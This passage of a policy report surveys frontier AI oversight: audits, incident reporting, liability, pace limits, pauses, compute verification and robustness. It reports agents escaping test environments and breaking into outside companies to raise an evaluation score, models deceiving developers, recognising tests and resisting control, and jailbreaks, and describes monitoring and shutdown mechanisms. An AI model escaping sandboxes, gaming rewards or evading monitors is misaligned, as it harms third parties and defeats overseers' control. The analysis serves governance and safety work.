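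Even a test that finishes on time can measure the wrong ability. Testers use proxies for weapons work, such as planning a harmless experiment of similar difficulty. *Declare and Justify* (2024) points out that a proxy is informative only if a model that fails it must also fail at the dangerous task. If there is an easier route to the weapon that does not need the tested skill, failing the proxy does not show that the model would fail at the weapons work. Experts can try to list the routes open to a human attacker, but this is much harder for an AI system acting on its own, because it may find routes that people miss.

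An audit covers more than a test because the auditor examines the company as well as the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) focuses on audits that include a developer's safety and security practices. For instance, an auditor could check that customers' requests actually pass through the filters described in the safety report. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends a law requiring every frontier developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator.

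If developers choose and pay their evaluators, an evaluator who finds too many problems may lose the next contract. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that because there are only about five frontier companies, the government could do the evaluations itself, faster and perhaps more independently than a new industry of private assessors. Whoever does them will have to keep changing their methods, because AI systems are evolving faster than the techniques for evaluating them, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

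### Evaluators inside companies

Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about each of its main models, but in September 2026 Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, takes this to concede that a long report may be incomplete. An outside tester who receives a finished model has the same problem, because the company decides which version to send and what to say about its training.

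Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee. They could read engineers' messages about a strange result, see which tests the company ran but left out of its report, and ask the people involved. Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun working with such evaluators.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would put dedicated examiners inside AI companies, a practice other industries have followed for decades. The American nuclear regulator stations inspectors at power plants, and bank supervisors keep examiners at the largest banks. The paper adds the example of the Pentagon, which places staff in its contractors' factories to watch weapons being built.

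Examiners were working inside the largest American banks before the 2008 financial crisis and did not prevent it. People who spend years alongside a company's staff can come to share their assumptions, which is partly why the nuclear regulator rotates its resident inspectors. Evaluators at AI companies have a further handicap, because they can warn the company, and perhaps the public, but cannot give orders.

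### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Unlike airlines, AI companies have no system for learning from each other's accidents, so one company may discover a way for agents to escape from a test environment months after a competitor did.

Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, with the shortest for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

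The definitions are narrow. In California, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if somebody dies or is hurt. A model's deception of its developer to get around safety controls counts without an injury, but only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the break-in at Hugging Face, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report it unless the agents had deceived the company in this way. *Trust but Verify* recommends that California make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

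The EU's definition has a different defect. The Act requires companies that provide models to report serious incidents, but it defines a serious incident as a malfunction of an AI *system*, such as a finished product built on a model. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that courts should read the definition in light of the law's purpose, so that it covers models too. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could argue that the definition covers only systems.

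Public counts of AI incidents are no substitute for mandatory reports. Wray (2026), in *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards*, cites Stanford's AI Index, which documented 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. That is a 55% increase, but far more people were using AI, and the total is a poor measure of near misses inside companies, which are the best warning of an extreme event. Companies might report more near misses if reporting were less risky. American pilots, for example, can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional mistake if they promptly report it to a confidential system run by NASA.

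Employees often know about a danger before an incident occurs. On 29 September 2026, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Two weeks later, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told a British parliamentary committee why they had left (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

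SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees who report a serious danger from catastrophic risks, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for such reports. But it protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who maintained the package service that OpenAI's agents misused and noticed strange files on it might not be protected. Whistleblowing also depends on someone recognising the danger and being willing to risk their career to report it, so it works best as a check on the other instruments.

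### Licensing and liability

All these measures produce information. Licensing also lets officials block an activity before it starts, because the company must first get their approval and bears the burden of proof. In 2026 Amodei called for a similar system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Frontier models would have to pass technical tests and audits, and the government would block or reverse the release of any that failed.

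Aviation shows how licensing can fail as well as what it can achieve. The FAA relied on Boeing employees for much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator would depend even more on the companies' expertise. It would also lack an agreed standard to test against, whereas the FAA can draw on a century of accidents. China comes closest to licensing AI today. Since 2023, many chatbots there have had to pass a security assessment before being offered to the public, though much of the assessment concerns political content.

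Liability applies after harm occurs, but the prospect of paying for damage gives a company a reason to be careful even where no regulator has thought of a rule. Under ordinary negligence law, victims must show that the developer was careless, which is difficult without an agreed standard of careful development. They must also show that the carelessness caused their loss, although the immediate cause may be a criminal who misused the model.

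Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. The EU's new product liability rules apply it to defective software sold from 9 December 2026, and cover death, injury and damage to private property. They also let a court presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. By contrast, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* warns that US legal protections for makers of military equipment can shield AI companies from liability when their models fail in military use, even if the companies should have foreseen the risk.

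Liability is weakest for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it has, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing a pandemic that would cost $10 trillion, which is an expected harm of $100 billion a year. If the company is worth $1 trillion, its own expected loss is at most $10 billion a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $20 billion a year would save society five times what it cost, but the company would lose $10 billion a year by paying for it.

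As a partial remedy, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that when a company causes a small harm through conduct that also risked a catastrophe, courts add punitive damages for the catastrophe that did not happen. If such conduct usually led to 100 small accidents for every disaster, the damages for each accident would include a hundredth of the disaster's cost. The company would therefore pay after the small accidents, while it still could. But a jury would have to estimate that ratio, which nobody can do with any confidence, and the method fails if the catastrophe comes without smaller accidents first.

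### What experts preferred in 2024

For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 experts to rate how well 27 measures would reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The 76 who took part rated three measures highest.

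| Measure | Share agreeing it would be effective, across the four risks |
|---|---|
| Incident reporting and sharing of security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 70–86% |
| Outside audits before deployment | 62–87% |

Whistleblower protection also did well, at 66–75%, and at least 91% of the experts thought each of the 27 measures technically feasible.

The survey told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators supervised it. The results therefore show how experts ranked the measures under ideal conditions, and their approval of audits doesn't extend to an audit that a developer may ignore once a deadline passes. Only 7.9% of the respondents, or about six people, worked in industry, where more people might have doubted that the measures would be carried out well.

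The four risks did not include loss of control. Two of the three favoured measures take effect before deployment. That seemed early enough in 2024, but by 2026 several of the most alarming incidents had happened before the models involved were released to the public.

### Models in use inside the company

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Rules tied to release do not cover it. Suppose staff use a new model for four months before launch, and outside testers receive it only for the last 30 days. By the time testing starts, staff have used the model for three months to write code, perhaps including code for its successor or for the software that monitors it. If the company never releases the model, outside testers do not test it at all.

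Evaluation can be dangerous too. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. Testing before release would not have prevented these incidents, because they happened during tests.

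SB 53 is one of the few laws that deal directly with internal deployment. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, so the state might not learn about the model in the example until it is almost ready for sale. The company writes the summary, and SB 53 gives the office no power to stop the use. The duties in the EU's AI Act depend on a company placing a model on the European market. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice are asked to manage risks throughout a model's life, but a model that a company keeps for its own staff in California may never come under the Act.

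Amodei's outline for legislation would close much of this gap. A company would have to complete a risk assessment each time it began training a frontier model or deployed one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. It would share sensitive details only with regulators or independent evaluators. Government agencies, or testing organisations they license, would test models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. The government could block training and internal use under a defined procedure meant to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions.

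Legislators would have to define when internal deployment begins. Developers save many versions of a model during training, and a few engineers may try one on a real task long before the model is finished. Assessing every version would overwhelm the company and the regulator, but if the law required only one assessment per named model, a company could keep improving that model for a year without another. It may work better to base the rule on what a model can access. A version confined to an isolated test machine would need little scrutiny, while one that can edit the company's source code, use the internet or start training runs would need a full assessment first.

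Some of the other instruments work as well before release as after it. Embedded evaluators can see which models the staff are using, employees can report concerns, and registration can start with the training run. For loss of control, these may matter more than pre-release testing, which gets more attention in the draft laws.

### From a voluntary accord to binding rules

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of checks. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

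On paper, the accord reaches further into a company than a test before release, because its first layer covers training. But it creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". The outside auditor reports to the company's board, so a regulator might never learn what the auditor found. The accord says that laws may eventually make sense. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

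The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published its AI Threat Prevention Act on 4 December 2026. The proposal would require independent safety testing before companies use or deploy dangerous systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones. As worded, the testing requirement appears to cover internal use.

In Europe, where binding duties already exist, advisers are more concerned with enforcing them. On 16 November 2026 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the European Commission's Chief Scientific Advisors issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They urge the EU to enforce the AI Act and resist pressure to weaken it. They would let low-risk uses move faster but require stronger testing and human oversight for highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse ones. They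 also want companies to report near misses and Europe to build its own capacity to evaluate AI. Without that capacity, the Commission could have a legal right to inspect a model but too few people able to do it.

### Britain's ten gaps

Britain has an internationally respected testing institute but no law on frontier AI. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the country's arrangements. The EU and California have filled some of the same gaps in their own jurisdictions.

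| Gap in Britain | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | Developers set their own | Developers set their own |
| Legal right of access to models | Yes | No |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Usually expected under the Code of Practice | Developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Controls on internal deployment, training and containment | Partial, through the Code | Summaries of risk only |
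| Safety evidence before release | Yes | A published report at release |
| Compulsory incident reporting | Yes | Yes |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | Yes | No |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| Liability and redress | Strict liability for defective software from 9 December 2026 | Ordinary lawsuits, plus fines the state can seek |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Mainly for safety staff |

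Neither the EU nor California has a separate rule for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights, although the argument for checking first is strongest for these. They also have not decided how much risk is acceptable, so their officials can more easily find that a company broke its own promises than that the promises were too weak.

The committee does not think one law could fill all ten gaps, so it recommends combining targeted regulation with a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, rights and remedies for people affected by AI, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. The convention matters because companies based in the United States and China build most of the leading models. Britain could stop a company from selling an untested model to British customers, but it has no authority over what that company's staff do with the model in San Francisco.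 The committee is collecting evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency in 2027 to secure a global agreement.

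## Slowing, halting and prohibiting development

Tests, audits and incident reports leave AI companies free to keep building more capable models. Other proposals would slow or stop that work. They differ in what they would stop and what would end the restrictions, though people often call all of them pauses.

| Measure | What it stops | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Pace limit | Nothing completely, but each advance takes longer | When legislators or companies lift the limit |
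| Conditional halt | A particular model or training run | When the developer meets a stated condition |
| General pause | All work on more capable models, by every developer it covers | On a set date, or when governments agree to resume |
| Prohibition | A type of system, such as superintelligence | No planned end |

### Pace limits

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, points out that this is a request to prepare, so people can support it whether or not they think AI is moving too fast today.

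Amodei's outline for legislation, published in November, would require a company that finished a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. AI companies have used models for small parts of this work for years, such as writing code to filter data, and it is hard to say where harmless help ends. Keeping the newest model out of all capabilities research during the wait avoids having to draw that line. Staff could still test and study the model, but the wait would end on schedule whatever they found, unless the agency extended it.

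Lifland estimates that such a wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The delay is short, probably because a company can keep using its previous model for research during each wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares this to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. If dangerously capable AI were six model generations away, the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days.

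Slowing AI development helps if researchers use the time to find out where the danger lies. If they learn nothing, the comparison to a slower car reaching the same cliff is fair. The value of slowing down therefore depends on how much they could learn in 84 days.

Another kind of pace limit restricts how much of its computing power a company can use to make models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses 64% for this purpose, and proposes a cap of 15%. The company could use the rest to serve customers or do safety research, so it would keep earning money from its existing models. This makes a cap easier to accept than a halt.

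| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| 60–90-day wait after each improvement | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
| 15% cap from January 2027 | About a year | Very rapid progress driven by AI that improves AI |

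All these estimates come from the AI Futures Project, whose staff favour the cap and whose past forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Larsen and Dean think even a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to negotiate a more durable agreement.

### OpenAI's two halts

OpenAI stopped some of its own work twice in 2026. Immediately after the break-in at Hugging Face, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes this halt to the break-in and to early evidence that Astra might have reached the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The company later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When that training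 resumed, OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while staff did smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour.

OpenAI also separated risky jobs from the internet and from one another, so that breaking through a single barrier would not be enough to get out. The monitoring it made compulsory for training also covers evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. After an alarm of the most serious kind, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

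The incident of 20 September, when an agent in training reached an outside chatbot, came about a month after OpenAI published these changes. If the 30-minute rule applied to that alarm, staff took about five times the allowed time to stop the job. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for the second time in three months and resumed after 11 days. It also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

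OpenAI now trains its frontier models without an internet connection. According to 日本時事新聞, a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and a separate mechanism can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The automatic stop addresses the problem that occurred in September. For other alarms, somebody has to order the cutoff, so any delay in giving the order adds to the response time.

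These halts show that a leading company can stop at short notice and use the time to fix specific faults. But OpenAI itself decided when to stop, which faults to fix and whether they were fixed. It said in September that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It had presumably been confident in its safeguards in August too, and nobody outside the company can check whether the condition has been met.

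### A general pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading lab did so. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a global agreement to temporarily pause, or at least slow, the development of new frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). But in November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". An agreement that also bound China would remove much of Amodei's worry about authoritarian states building AI first, though it would still delay the technology's benefits.

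Lifland would have the United States pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an agreement. If China was determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The United States would risk giving up part of its lead for nothing. Lifland thinks the lead is too short to be a good reason not to pause, since making advanced AI safe would take many more years than the United States is ahead.

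The most detailed plan for a worldwide halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and supervise those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training GPT-4 in 2022 probably took about 20 times as many operations as the ban would allow. The coalition would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, but people could go on using existing AI systems. The halt would last until development could continue safely.

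### Red lines and bans

A red line is an agreed limit on what people may build AI to do or let it do, such as a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons without a human decision. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, has the support of more than 300 prominent people, including 15 winners of Nobel Prizes or the Turing Award. The organisers' announcement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. With less than a month until that deadline, the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to report incidents to each other, but not to limit its development. The campaign's list of dangers, which runs from engineered pandemics to disinformation and mass unemployment, may also be too broad for a quick agreement, since governments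 that would accept a rule about pandemics may not want one about jobs.

National politicians have started to propose bans on superintelligent AI, with bills in both the United States and Britain, as Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Either bill would be legally binding if it passed. In September 2026, a group of heads of state also issued a nonbinding statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*.

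Bans on superintelligence are generally harder to enforce than red lines on particular uses of AI. Inspectors can check whether a missile command system requires a person to approve a launch, but they can't examine a superintelligent system before it exists, and once it exists the ban has already failed. A workable ban therefore has to cover something earlier, such as large training runs, particular test results or a particular design.

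Some proposed bans could be lifted if certain conditions were met. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a prohibition that would last until two very demanding conditions are met: broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely, and strong public support for building it.

### Systems that nobody can test safely

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, an article in *Science*, that governments should ban one type of AI because no test could show that it was safe. They call these systems long-term planning agents. Such an agent chooses between plans according to how well each one serves a goal over a long period. For instance, a company might use reinforcement learning to produce an agent that collects as much reward as it can over several years. The argument has four steps:

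1. A sufficiently capable agent of this kind would have a reason to stop people from interfering with its reward, and might succeed.
2. A test that gives the agent a real opportunity to escape human control is dangerous.
3. A test without a real opportunity is uninformative, because a capable agent may realise this and behave well.
4. No test is therefore both safe and informative, so governments should not let anyone build such agents, and should control the resources needed to build them.

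The Hugging Face break-in gives some support to the first step. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's agents broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation. So agents sometimes pursue a reward by means their developers never wanted. This falls far short of permanently resisting human control, and people were able to stop these agents. The incident supports the second step more directly, because it happened during a test.

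The third step is more doubtful. A test could be both safe and informative if testers built a fake escape route that the agent couldn't distinguish from a real one. Today's models often recognise tests, which supports Cohen and colleagues' argument, but testers may get better at disguising them. Testers can also inspect a model's internal activity instead of relying on its behaviour. OpenAI's monitoring already begins with detectors that do this, though nobody has shown that such detectors would reveal a hidden long-term goal.

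Testing weaker versions might also give some warning if dangerous behaviour grew gradually with ability, but not if an agent resisted control only once it could expect to succeed. The third step therefore looks reasonable for very capable agents, given present methods. Better methods could overturn it, so it supports a halt until they exist more than it supports a permanent ban.

The last step depends on how likely the danger is. Suppose that in the release-or-delay example no test could tell whether the system was hazardous. The company would then learn nothing by delaying, and the choice would be between releasing the system and never building it, which is worth 0. Releasing it is worth 100(1 − p) − 10,000p, which falls below 0 when p is more than about 1%. With perfect tests, a delay was worthwhile above 0.1%. The chance of disaster must therefore be about ten times as high to justify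 banning an untestable system as to justify that delay, because a ban gives up all the benefits. Someone who accepts Hubinger's 10% would still favour the ban by a wide margin.

Cohen and colleagues also need to define which systems their ban on long-term planning agents covers. In early 2024, language models were trained mostly to predict human writing. Developers have since made much more use of reinforcement learning, often on tasks that take hours, so a broad reading of "long-term planning" might include ordinary programming agents. Cohen and colleagues propose that regulators estimate the resources, including computing power, needed to build a dangerously capable agent, and restrict systems built with that much. The ban's reliability would therefore depend on the accuracy of those estimates.

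### Checking that others have stopped

A company or country is more likely to stop if it can verify that its rivals have stopped too. Computing power is the easiest thing to check, because it requires physical equipment. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 29,000 of these chips for 100 days. Including cooling, they would use around 40 megawatts of electricity, enough for tens of thousands of homes.

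Inspectors could start with the supply of chips. A handful of companies make nearly all the advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits on them. Governments could record each new chip when it leaves the factory and whenever it changes hands. Tracking the millions of chips that companies have already bought would be harder. Inspectors could then use satellite images and electricity records to find large undeclared data centres.

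Finding a data centre does not show what its owners use it for, since the same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions. Inspectors would have to look at records of the work. In the longer web version of the proposal for a compute cap, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how this might work within one country:

1. Each company logs every job its chips do, including who started it, how long it ran, and which model or data it used.
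2. The company sorts the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that do not.
3. Every two weeks or so, it publishes the totals, together with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it counted as harmless.
4. An outside auditor checks the figures.

A company could cheat by renting chips elsewhere and leaving them out of the log, or by labelling capabilities research as something else. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method would not withstand this, but think extra checks could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of all the company's computing power, a company that reported using 15%, the most the cap allowed, might really be using 21%, which is 40% more.

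Developers could also falsify the logs. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) suggests having chips save occasional snapshots of a model during training. Inspectors would later repeat a small part of the training from one snapshot and check whether it produces the next. They wouldn't have to repeat the whole run, because a developer who cheats cannot know which part they will choose.

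Verifying limits on AI development would be much harder between rival countries. Nuclear inspectors have worked in foreign facilities for decades, but chips have many more uses than uranium. Chinese inspectors in an American data centre might learn trade secrets or see military work, and China would be just as wary of American inspectors. Engineers would have to develop equipment that both sides trusted to confirm what a chip was doing without revealing anything else.

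Limits on AI development need enforcement as well as detection. Within one country, courts can fine a company that breaks a limit or order it to stop. No court can do the same to the United States or China, so a treaty between them would depend on each side's ability to resume development if the other cheated. That could be enough if violations were detected quickly. If a secret project needed a year to gain a dangerous lead and inspectors found it after three months, the other side would have nine months to respond, or less if better algorithms sped up the project.

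### Why limits on computing power wear out

Better training methods weaken a treaty limit on computing power, just as they weaken a registration threshold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year, and possibly tenfold or more, though the estimates are very uncertain. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in about four years if the requirement fell threefold a year, or in two years if it fell tenfold. MIRI's limit would by then permit models as capable as today's, which is why its agreement also restricts research into better methods.

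The problem is also more immediate than many people had assumed. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which put them below the threshold in California's law.

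A training run of 10²⁴ operations needs only about 290 H100s for 100 days. They would use about as much electricity as a large supermarket, so satellites will not find them. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) argues that this is very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. To cover small clusters, MIRI's plan would put any group of more than 16 H100s under supervision. Sixteen would take about five years to do 10²⁴ operations, but a group just over the limit could be hidden in a great many places.

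In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's figure covers most of its models but not necessarily the strongest, which may have used more. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers need it for the final training run and for the many experiments that lead to better methods. A cap on a company's total research computing should therefore remain more effective than a threshold for single models.

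Limits could also apply to what training achieves instead of what goes into it. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. A related measure is perplexity. A perplexity of four means the model is as unsure of the next token as if it had four equally likely choices. Under the proposal, developers would keep loss above an agreed level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a particular milestone.

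Better methods can lower a model's pretraining loss, as can more chips. Cotra and Denain found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in roughly the previous three years (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). A limit on computing power would not cover whatever part of this came from better methods.

A limit on pretraining loss would leave out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. If governments limited pretraining alone, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also manipulate the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*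 (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still support the limit as a starting point that developers could improve.

### What counts as making AI more capable

Any limit on capabilities research must define it, which is difficult because much safety research also makes models more useful. Training models to follow instructions, for example, makes them both easier to control and easier to sell. Westover and Sheffield (2026) observe in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. Nobody could evade a limit based on that definition, but it would also stop safety research.

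They prefer a narrower definition that errs on the side of counting too much, because they think counting too little would do more harm. Work that uses little computing power can be classified either way, since it hardly affects the total. This seems sensible for a cap, under which a company can still do some of the research that officials have misclassified. A complete ban needs a more precise definition, because the same mistake could end a useful line of safety research.

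### When to lift a halt

If researchers keep discovering better methods during a halt, AI may advance suddenly when the halt ends. For example, if methods became five times more efficient each year, developers could get 25 times as much out of the same chips immediately after a two-year halt on large training runs. Someone could also steal the unused methods, or a company could break the rules and use them to catch up very quickly.

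Larsen and colleagues reply that nearly every way of slowing AI leads, to some degree, to faster progress afterwards. This makes a halt harmful only if the faster progress does more damage than the extra time prevented. Governments can raise a limit in steps instead of removing it all at once, or restrict research into new methods as well. Restricting research is harder to enforce because some of it needs few chips.

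Governments would also need to decide what evidence would justify resuming development and who would judge it. If the condition is too vague, a company can resume when it likes. But if Cohen and colleagues are right about testing, requiring proof of safety would make a temporary halt permanent. An expiry date prevents this by requiring people who want a longer halt to argue for it, though they may have no new evidence by then. Pachocki's milestone is a reasonable compromise as long as people outside the companies define it and check whether developers have reached it.

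Smaller training runs, like those OpenAI continued in August, are one source of the needed evidence. MIRI's agreement would also allow small runs, but it would ban some research, so officials would have to decide which safety experiments could continue.

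## Robustness: what it is and how much of it models have

Robustness is the degree to which a model keeps behaving acceptably when its inputs are unfamiliar or chosen to make it fail. Before lifting a halt, officials would want evidence that new models behave acceptably in situations nobody has tested. A robustness figure can describe the model alone or the model together with its filters and monitoring. Ziosi and colleagues treat these separately, as model-level and system-level mitigations. The difference is large in practice, and published figures often mix the two.

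### Unfamiliar and hostile inputs

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a model's training data and those in which it is used. This can happen without anyone intending it, such as when someone writes in Zulu to a model trained mostly on English conversations, or when an agent trained on one-hour tasks is given one that lasts a week. An adversarial input is designed to make a model fail or break its rules. The two overlap, because attackers often succeed with inputs unlike anything in the training data.

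Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, θ, to minimise its average loss. The loss, L, measures how bad the model's answer to an input x is when the right answer is y. Researchers have two standard ways of making this objective more demanding. One is to minimise the average loss under the worst permitted change to each input:

min over θ of E_P [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E_P is the average over examples from the training distribution P, δ is a change to an input, and Δ is the set of changes an attacker may make. For a spam filter, Δ might contain every way of adding ten words to an email. For each email, the inner step is to find the ten words that most increase the filter's error, and the outer step is to adjust the filter to do better on the altered emails. Nobody can search all of Δ, so in practice developers train the model on examples altered by the strongest attack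 they have, a method called adversarial training.

The other objective is to minimise the loss under the worst distribution within a set around the training data:

min over θ of max over Q in U of E_Q [ L(θ, x, y) ]

Here U is the set of distributions, and Q is the one on which the model performs worst. Suppose 5% of the requests in the training data are in Zulu, and a developer can choose between two models with these failure rates.

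| | English requests | Zulu requests | Average with 5% Zulu | Average with 50% Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 40% | 2.95% | 20.5% |
| Model B | 3% | 6% | 3.15% | 4.5% |

Ordinary training favours Model A because it has the lower average on the training mix. If U contains every mix with up to 50% Zulu, the second objective favours Model B by a wide margin.

Both objectives apply maximin within a limited set that somebody has to choose. A spam filter that withstands any ten added words may still fail when an attacker rewrites the whole email. An extreme shift lies outside any set that developers specify in advance, so neither objective covers it. For example, the first model able to switch off its own monitoring unnoticed would be in a situation that no earlier model had been in, so its developers would have no real examples to train on.

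Enlarging the set does not solve this. If U contained every possible distribution, the worst one would contain only the input that the model handles worst. A model with one catastrophic failure would then score as badly as a model with thousands, just as maximin ranks two policies equally if both leave some chance of disaster. Developers therefore train against a limited set and hope that the robustness carries over to other inputs.

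### How a failure could lead to extreme harm

Safety training usually teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests without removing the knowledge needed to answer them, so anyone who gets past the refusal can use that knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that jailbroken systems answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as similarly capable models with no safeguards. The institute also found that the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with frontier models as for a group with only the internet. Causing a pandemic would take much more than a written protocol, but refusals are supposed to stop a malicious novice before they have one.

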